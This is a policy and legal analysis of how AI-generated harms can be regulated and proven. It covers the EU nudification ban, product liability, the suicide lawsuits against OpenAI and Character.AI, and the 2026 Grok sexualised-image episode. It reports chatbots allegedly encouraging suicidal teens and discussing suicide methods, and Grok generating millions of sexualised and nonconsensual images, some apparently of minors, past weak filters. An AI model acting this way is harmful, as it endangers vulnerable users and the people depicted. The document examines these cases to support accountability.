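Supporters of output rules sometimes understate the risk that officials and platforms will misjudge an output. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a platform risks a penalty if it refuses a valid request, but faces no liability for removing a lawful picture in good faith. The statute gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for contesting the removal. A cautious platform will therefore remove pictures it has doubts about. If somebody falsely reports a photographer's consensual nude or a newsworthy picture, the platform has two days to investigate and little reason to risk a penalty by leaving the picture up.

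Rules on features can restrict more than rules on outputs, since they forbid a tool before anyone has used it unlawfully. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI and thinks people should shun nudification apps, but considers the law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". This objection is to how Minnesota drafted its law and leaves open whether a narrower one would survive. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) raised a similar concern about the European ban before its adoption. In *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, they welcomed the ban but wanted legislators to make sure it would not catch legitimate uses.

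Free expression is also a problem for the verification-first view, because a duty to disclose compels speech. Mei (2026) argues that the U.S. Supreme Court has shifted since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editorial control. Once courts treat content moderation as editorial judgement, laws that compel or prohibit it presumptively violate the First Amendment. Mei thinks this shift risks detaching free speech law from its democratic purposes.

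At least one company has successfully extended that reasoning to reports about its moderation. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

Disclosure duties seem most vulnerable to this objection when they cover contested categories such as hate speech, where verification could also do the least to settle disputes. To report how much hate speech its system produced, a company must take a public position on what hate speech is. But it can report how many nudification requests its filter refused without taking a side in a political dispute, and it can show an inspector its logs in confidence without publishing anything.

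### The European ban, step by step

The European Union's ban on nudification systems contains both kinds of rule, so it is a useful test of how much a regulator can do without looking inside a system. The European Parliament approved the package containing the ban by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The vote is consistent with the claim about consensus, although the package also dealt with many other matters.

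The first step is to decide whether the material is of the prohibited kind. Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. The person must have consented to that particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for the original photograph is not enough. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, "realistic" refers to the depiction of the person, not the scene, so a lifelike nude of a real woman on the moon would count but a cartoon would not. Article 5(1b) exempts edits to existing intimate pictures that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, such as replacing the background.

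Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent but leaves room for defences in national law, which, according to the preamble, can include testing whether a system complies with the ban. All of this concerns the output, and an official can decide most of it by looking at the picture and talking to the person it shows.

The second step is to decide who is responsible. The AI Act calls someone who uses a system under their own authority a "deployer". Article 5(1a) prohibits use only when a deployer's purpose is to make such material, and the preamble excludes accidents. Stanciuc reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out purely personal, non-professional use. The man who used Photomill to humiliate a former colleague would probably fall under criminal law instead.

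Article 5(1a) applies to providers in two cases. The first is when a system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider's website advertises that its system can undress any woman from a single photograph, an official can establish the system's purpose by reading the home page, and the prohibition would apply even if the system had better safeguards.

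If a provider says it serves only people who want nude pictures of themselves, the preamble expects it to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent. An inspector can test this by uploading a volunteer's photograph without any proof that she agreed. Very few cases under the first limb should therefore depend on facts that only the company has. However, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained accessible after the ban took effect.

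The second limb is for general systems. The preamble makes clear that providers may go on developing the technical ability to generate and alter images. To prove that such a system breaches the ban by producing prohibited material, an authority has to show several things:

| Element | Evidence for it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The system's design, training or features made the outcome foreseeable | Earlier complaints, experience with similar systems, the provider's own tests | Partly public |
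| Others can reproduce the outcome | Repeated requests from ordinary accounts | Outside the company, until it changes the system |
| The user did not need to modify the system significantly | The steps the user took | With the user, or in the logs |
| Safeguards did not reliably prevent the outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse | How the filters work, what they block, which tricks defeat them | Mostly inside the company |
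| Safeguards did not correct misuse that the provider saw or heard about | Complaints, and records of what the provider changed afterwards | Complaints outside, change records inside |

A provider needs safeguards that perform both of the last two functions, so on a natural reading, falling short on either one is a breach.

Even here, an outsider can sometimes prove nearly everything. If plain requests from new accounts produce nude pictures of volunteers 40 times out of 50, the outcome is reproducible and the safeguards do not reliably prevent it. The authority does not need to know whether the company installed a poor filter or none. It could also compare the model with the other big models. If none of them allowed this in January 2026, as the Harvard Gazette's interviewee said, the provider would struggle to argue that prevention was beyond the state of the art.

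Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate. If somebody trains an ordinary model on pornography, the original developer can argue that this was a significant technical modification. The person who then offers the altered model as a nudification service falls under the first limb. The preamble adds that the duty to correct misuse depends on how the provider released the system, including as open source, presumably because a developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls.

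Evidence from inside the company becomes decisive in a case like the Photomill whose filter stopped 97 of every 100 nudification requests. An inspector who gets a few requests past the filter cannot tell whether the filter is poor or the inspector was lucky. The authority needs the logs, the results for comparable systems, and a record of when the company learned about the trick that worked.

Kitson notes that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers. However, the regulation puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcement for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can request information and inspect premises to obtain internal evidence, but its inspectors still have to find out whether the records are complete and truthful.

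The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so its advice to providers may still change. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the Commission made providers responsible for not releasing systems "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose and expected safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

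The preamble says safeguards should be reasonable for the particular system. For example, a company that runs its model through its own website might have to track and report misuse, because it can see what users do there. Neither the binding text nor the preamble's test of adequacy gives a figure for how much a safeguard must prevent.

Even with complete logs, an authority would have to decide whether Photomill's three failures in a hundred are acceptable, and two honest officials could disagree about that while agreeing on every measurement.

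## The case for making providers liable when the facts cannot be established

Courts often decide cases without finding out exactly what happened. When the evidence is insufficient, the party with the burden of proof loses, and in most injury cases that is the injured person. Supporters of provider liability argue that for AI-generated harms the burden should fall on the provider, because the provider built the system, decides which records to keep and can easily read them.

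Under such a rule, nobody has to inspect Photomill in advance. If the woman in the picture sues, the court orders the company to produce its logs and explain its filter. Photomill may win if the logs show a good filter, but if it has deleted them, it loses as though it had no filter. The court may never learn whether the filter was good, but it holds Photomill liable because the company could have kept the records.

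Suppose each successful claim costs Photomill €100,000. It expects to lose 20 per cent of claims if its logs show a working filter, and 90 per cent if it has no logs. If the filter works, keeping logs would save it an average of €70,000 per claim, which is probably more than they cost to store. A company without a filter would rather not have logs, but it would still lose 90 per cent of claims, so it has a reason to install a filter. The state pays nothing to examine companies that hurt nobody, and no official has to decide in advance what counts as good evidence.

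### Negligence, strict liability and presumptions

How much a claimant must find out about a provider depends on the kind of liability. In a negligence claim, she must prove that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and that this caused her injury. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that Walters had no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. Most such evidence concerns safeguards, and AI companies hold it.

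Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, provided the claimant proves harm, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. The claimant may be able to prove the defect from the output alone if the product was plainly less safe than people are entitled to expect.

However, safeguards can still matter because of how courts define a defect. Many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is hard to answer without knowing what the company tried. California has made this easier for claimants since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. It is also unclear whether American courts will apply strict liability to language models, since they have usually treated software as a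 service and not a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court treats a fact as true once the claimant has proved another fact that is easier to prove, unless the defendant disproves the presumed fact. Legislators can add such a presumption to either kind of liability.

| Rule | The claimant must prove | The provider must prove, to win |
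|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care, causation, harm | Nothing, unless the claimant's evidence is strong |
| Strict liability | Defect, causation, harm | Nothing, unless it relies on a special defence |
| Strict liability with a presumed defect | The easier fact, causation, harm | That the product was not defective |
| Strict liability with presumed defect and causation | The easier facts, harm | That there was no defect, or that it did not cause the harm |

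### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes close to the bottom row of the table. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a new model behind an existing chatbot is a new product.

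A claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

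Once there is a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it. If the company has disclosed its evidence but the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties", for example because the technology is complex, the court must also presume any defect or causal link that she shows is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule may not help with Photomill's deleted logs. It covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a court could reasonably decide that deleted records are not. The woman would then have to rely on the fallback. The directive contains no duty to keep logs, so it deals more clearly with a company that hides its records than with one that never kept any. The rules in American federal courts have a similar gap. A judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only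 if the company should have preserved them for litigation and destroyed them to deprive its opponent of them.

The directive also has a closed list of harms:

- death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

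Reputation is not on the list, and the directive's preamble says that an infringement of privacy does not trigger liability by itself. A local official whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster would have to use national defamation law. The woman in the Photomill picture has no claim for humiliation alone. But if the picture causes her to develop depression and a doctor diagnoses it, she can claim against Photomill even though she never used it. The company cannot reduce its liability by blaming the man who typed the request. She could also argue that the court should presume a defect because Photomill broke the ban on nudification systems, but the court would have to accept that the ban is a product safety requirement.

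Dangerous advice is a harder case because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. A newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could say that its answers are information too. A claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, and the directive does not settle which description is right.

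The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It dealt with negligence and other fault-based claims under national law, which can cover harms missing from the product liability list. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The disclosure rule would not have covered most image generators and chatbots, which are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the withdrawal matters less for deepfakes than it may seem. But people who suffer reputational or privacy harm still depend on their own country's rules of evidence.

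### How evidence reached the American courts

Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies under ordinary injury law. Their cases show how claimants obtain conversation records and how much those records prove.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she argued for strict liability. Her evidence included screenshots in which Setzer told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it appeared to normalise or even encourage them, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

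She and the company disagree about whether she could get the rest of the conversations. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, she told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company was withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets. Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports that a company spokesperson denied ever refusing her the chat logs.

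Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats this distinction as critical. These early rulings concerned what Garcia could argue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. Lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to discuss the settlement with Fortune (2026). In late February the settlement was still pending and lawyers were fighting over fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

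Matthew and Maria Raine had much fuller records when they sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his devices after his death. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) pleads both strict liability and negligence. It alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam and discouraged him from letting his family see the signs. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 with over 90 per cent confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations. The flags matter most to the negligence claim, because they bear on what the company could have known.

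OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its defence. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors from years before he used it. Both sides can count the warnings and the harmful replies. They disagree about whether the product was defective and whether it caused the death, which a tamper-proof copy of every message would not settle.

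The estate of Suzanne Adams had less evidence. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in August 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, report that the public knew of these chats because Soelberg had posted videos of himself scrolling through them. The videos do not show him discussing the killing. The estate says in its lawsuit that OpenAI declined to provide the full chat history. Adams never used ChatGPT, so she had no account or messages of her own.

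American courts can order large-scale disclosure during a lawsuit. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A sample of that size could show how often a chatbot gives a certain kind of answer, which a single family's records cannot. OpenAI objected that the order put its users' privacy at risk, as storing logs does in general.

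In February 2026 a California court coordinated a group of cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' (listed in Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). By 1 December the number had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that in late 2026 the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. More than two years after Garcia filed her lawsuit, the American cases have produced much evidence and at least one important settlement, but they have not yet shown how courts will treat causation.

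### What disclosure cannot prove

Causation is difficult to prove even with perfect records because a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 patients with a certain illness stop taking their medicine and end up in hospital, and that the figure is 15 among otherwise similar patients who use a defective chatbot that plays down the danger of stopping. If the chatbot prevents no cases, the chance that it caused any particular one of those 15 injuries is (15 − 10)/15, or one in three. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject all 15 claims, although the chatbot caused five of the injuries, while a court that presumes causation would accept all 15 and make the company pay for three times the harm it did.

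Supporters of liability can reply that the company is free to rebut the presumption, and that a court could award each patient a third of her loss. But calculating that share requires measuring both rates, and the company has most of the data on its own users. Liability therefore still requires verification, but moves it into the courtroom and gives the provider a reason to do it.

In negligence, a claimant must also show that the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under strict liability, the company's knowledge would matter less, but the claimant would still have to show that a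 defect in the chatbot contributed to the shooting.

Compensation also comes after the injury, and money does not bring back a child or remove a picture from a colleague's phone. The usual reply is that the prospect of paying damages, like the prospect of a fine, makes companies more careful beforehand. Courts can also order changes, and the Raines have asked for safeguards for minors as well as damages. Somebody then has to check whether the new safeguards work, just as when a regulator accepts a company's promise to fix a problem.

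### People who never sue

A disclosure rule helps only those who already know enough to make a plausible claim. The Raines alleged in their complaint that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched their son's devices. Someone who loses her job because a chatbot gave her employer false information about her may never learn why. Others know what happened but cannot afford a lawyer, or have lost too little to interest one. Futurism reported that another mother's case against Character.AI went to private arbitration. She said the company had tried to limit its liability to $100, but the company denied this to Ars Technica. If only one victim in twenty sues and wins, the provider pays for about a twentieth of the harm, unless a court adds punitive damages.

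There are several ways to widen access. The European directive lets others sue on behalf of injured people where the law permits it, and companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the claimant can sue the importer or any authorised representative of the manufacturer. In the United States, public officials can sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. A state that sues over a misleading claim may not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, but it must still show that the claim was misleading.

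These measures suit large companies with many users and plenty of money. They do little about Photomill, which a court in the Union cannot easily reach. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone who releases a nudification model as a hobby may owe nothing.

### Insurers as inspectors

A company facing large and uncertain claims will usually want insurance. If careful and careless providers pay the same price, the careful ones have a reason to buy less cover, a problem known as adverse selection. An insurer can avoid this by inspecting its customers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could similarly demand test results, logs and an outside audit before setting a price.

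This seems to concede the main point of the verification-first view, since someone still checks the system before anyone is hurt. Supporters of liability would say that it matters who does the checking. Unlike a regulator, an insurer loses its own money if it is too trusting, and it has an incentive to stop testing when another test would cost more than it is likely to save.

Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies. The largest AI companies can pay many claims themselves, but small ones may go without cover and close if they lose a case. The European directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030, so its drafters evidently did not assume that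 companies would be able to get it.

Even a willing insurer has little reason to check for harms that seldom lead to successful claims. It would probably examine how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, because those cases can cost millions. It would be much less interested in how often an image site's pictures humiliate people who cannot find out who made them, or how often a chatbot tells a single reader something false about someone else.

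## Missing facts or missing enforcement: Grok and the nudification websites

The enforcement view holds that regulators know enough about AI-generated harms but lack the will, reach or staff to act. If this is right, better records would mostly give them more evidence that they wouldn't use.

As the European ban on nudification systems took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more rules for AI or should enforce the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms such as X to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

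Anyone who read the reports could see that Grok was missing, and the European Commission could have asked why without inspecting the model. Vergnolle argues that the law already required X to cover Grok in them, because the chatbot was either part of X's service or a related system. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the U.S. government on European regulators to enforce the act less, but gives no evidence that this pressure delayed the Grok case. Political timidity is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the slow enforcement.

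By contrast, X gave itself the "low risk" rating, and readers could not tell what it was based on. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A regulator would have wanted to know that in 2025, but the press did not report it until February 2026, after the damage was done.

### What people knew about Grok, and when

Grok has a public account on X. Until January 2026, anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

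*The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) traces the warning signs back to August 2024, when Grok's new image features produced explicit pictures of people without their consent. Branch works for Public Citizen, a campaign group. By mid-2025, journalists were reporting that X users asked Grok to "remove her clothes". Civil society organisations had warned the White House that Grok's protections were below industry norms. PoliticsHome reported that in November 2025 more than 30 MPs and peers asked Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to urgently investigate whether X was breaking the Online Safety Act. In late December, Elon Musk announced a feature that let users edit any picture on X with one click.

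| Date | What the public knew | What only xAI could know | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December to 5 January | One-click editing takes off; researchers find that about half of Grok's pictures show people in minimal attire | Which filters ran, and when staff first noticed the problem | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 to 11 January | A British hotline finds criminal images of girls; X limits the feature to paying users | How many such pictures the app and website made in private | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
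| 12 to 15 January | X promises to stop showing real people in revealing clothing | What its engineers changed, and in which products | Ofcom and California's attorney general open investigations |
| 20 to 26 January | Two estimates put the number of sexualised pictures in the millions; the app and website still make explicit ones | The true number, and what users had asked for | The European Commission opens formal proceedings |
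| February | Journalists get sexualised pictures from most of their test prompts | Why the restrictions let those prompts through | French authorities search X's Paris offices; Britain's data protection authority opens a case; Ofcom announces its own tests |
| June to September | Sexualised pictures of real women are still on Grok's website; a Canadian centre reports that Grok still generates banned content | When users made the pictures, and how often the filters fail | The main cases stay open |
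| October to December | Ofcom has gathered extensive evidence but published no findings on Grok | Whatever X has not handed over | Ofcom narrows its case; the European ban on nudification systems takes effect |

From mid-January, Ofcom as well as xAI may have had some of the facts in the third column. Ofcom (2026) said in a February update that it had sent X legally binding requests for information within a week or so of opening its case, and that X would face fines for incomplete or inaccurate answers. The public does not know what X replied, so outsiders cannot tell whether Ofcom has been slow because it lacks facts or for some other reason.

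### How outsiders counted the pictures

Outsiders could count Grok's pictures only because Grok published them. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted over the previous eight days and used one of Google's AI models to classify them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that about 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis, and that a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The model classified 2 per cent of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

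*Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, by Conger, Freedman and Thompson of the New York Times, uses data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The journalists ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

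The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised. Researchers used AI and a manual review to identify 101 of those as likely to show children. Scaling both counts up to 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 likely to show children.

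Sampling error hardly matters for the larger figure, adding or subtracting about 30,000 images at 95 per cent confidence. It matters more for the smaller figure, which is based on a count of only 101 and ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool add more uncertainty. The centre reported an F1 score of 95 per cent. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags). A tool could get that score if nearly a tenth of the images it flagged were not sexualised, or if it missed nearly a tenth of the sexualised ones. The true total could therefore be between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, provided the tool was as accurate on these images as on the ones used to test it.

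The definition of "sexualised" has the largest effect on the count. The centre counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a sexual pose or situation, sexual fluids, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary picture of a woman in swimwear on a beach would count. The researchers did not have the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell which pictures showed real people who had not consented, or whether the originals were already sexualised. The centre states these limits plainly.

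Later writers have dropped the centre's qualifications. Branch describes the 3 million images as "nonconsensual", but the centre did not assess consent. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The centre estimated that 23,000 sexualised images "appear to depict children", under a definition of "sexualised" that includes swimwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. Some of those images may well have been criminal, but nobody has shown that all of them were. "At least" is also wrong, because the true number could be lower than the estimate.

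The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, reported in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. A few such images are more useful to a prosecutor applying an output rule than an estimate of millions, so the case against Grok does not need the stronger claim.

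The missing prompts, which only xAI has, matter to a regulator judging the system because they would show how explicit a request had to be before a filter caught it.

None of these counts includes pictures made privately in Grok's app or on its website. In June 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covered a report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Most of that use may have been lawful, but researchers counting posts on X in January could not have discovered how common it was.

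### Whether the restrictions worked

X limited Grok's image editing to paying users on about 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's study, found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January.

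The organisation took this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards, which is probably right. But the share might also have fallen because the paywall drove away the users who most wanted such pictures. An improvement caused by safeguards would be more likely to last if X dropped the paywall, but counting posts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The improvement was also limited to X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce pictures of full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than those from the account on X. Removal was incomplete too. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of apparent children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January. Even after X took a post down, anyone with the image's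 direct address could still open it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the new limits by giving Grok prompts that described realistic abuse. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a second round five days later, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67 per cent). With so few prompts, the fall could be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. Reuters also reported, in a story carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the same numbers.

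These tests, which needed no cooperation from xAI, showed that ordinary users could reproduce the harm and that competitors had prevented it. Those two facts are a large part of what an authority would have to prove under the new European ban. The tests did not show why the restrictions failed, or whether xAI had tried to apply them to the app and website.

In June, outsiders could not tell whether Grok's safeguards were still failing, because they did not know when users had made the sexualised pictures on its website. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) describes a review of hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on the site. Dozens were sexualised, including some of people who had not consented, but the pages showed no time stamps. xAI had failed to remove old material if the pictures dated from before January, but its safeguards were still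 failing if users had made them in May. xAI could have settled the question by looking up the dates. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), xAI removed the links that the reporters had found, so outsiders could no longer examine them.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found Grok still generating banned content in September.

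Over the year, xAI did the most to fix the publicly visible part of Grok. The verification-first view predicts this, because nobody could check the private part. But other explanations also fit. British law, for instance, gave Ofcom more power over pictures shared on X than over pictures made in private. Sexual content is also part of what xAI sells. Musk wrote in March that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. A company with that policy might keep its private tools permissive even if inspectors could check them.

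### What the authorities did with what they knew

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, blocking Grok around 11 January, less than two weeks after the surge began. They acted based only on the pictures, and a government can block a service without making any finding about its filters. But blocking also cuts off lawful users, and Branch notes that neither country is a model of liberal democracy.

European authorities instead began by collecting evidence. The Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. These steps would be unlikely if the authorities merely lacked the will to act. They evidently thought xAI and X held facts they needed.

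Several obstacles combined in the British case. When X announced its restrictions in January, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept investigating what had gone wrong. In February it said that the Online Safety Act did not allow it to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The act covers content that users share with each other or find through a search service, and it requires age checks for pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, generally falls outside the act unless it is pornographic, and better evidence would not have changed that. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate case covering how xAI developed Grok and whether it had appropriate safeguards.

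Ofcom also decided to have its researchers test the system in February and March, using their own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, 2026).

The latest account is Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October. Ofcom found that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a completed age check could still open age-gated pornography on X. X changed its systems immediately when Ofcom raised this. This is a small success for verification, because a regulator found a fault and got it fixed. However, Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

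Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, and narrowed the case to illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It said this would let it proceed in "a timely and efficient way", which sounds as if it was short of time and staff. But it also said it was still gathering evidence on whether it had reasonable grounds to believe X had broken the law. After nine months of using its formal powers, it had not issued even a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

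The European Commission's case may take longer. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome in December. According to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, opening the case also stopped national regulators in the EU from enforcing the act over the same suspected breaches. A delay at the Commission can therefore hold up national enforcement too.

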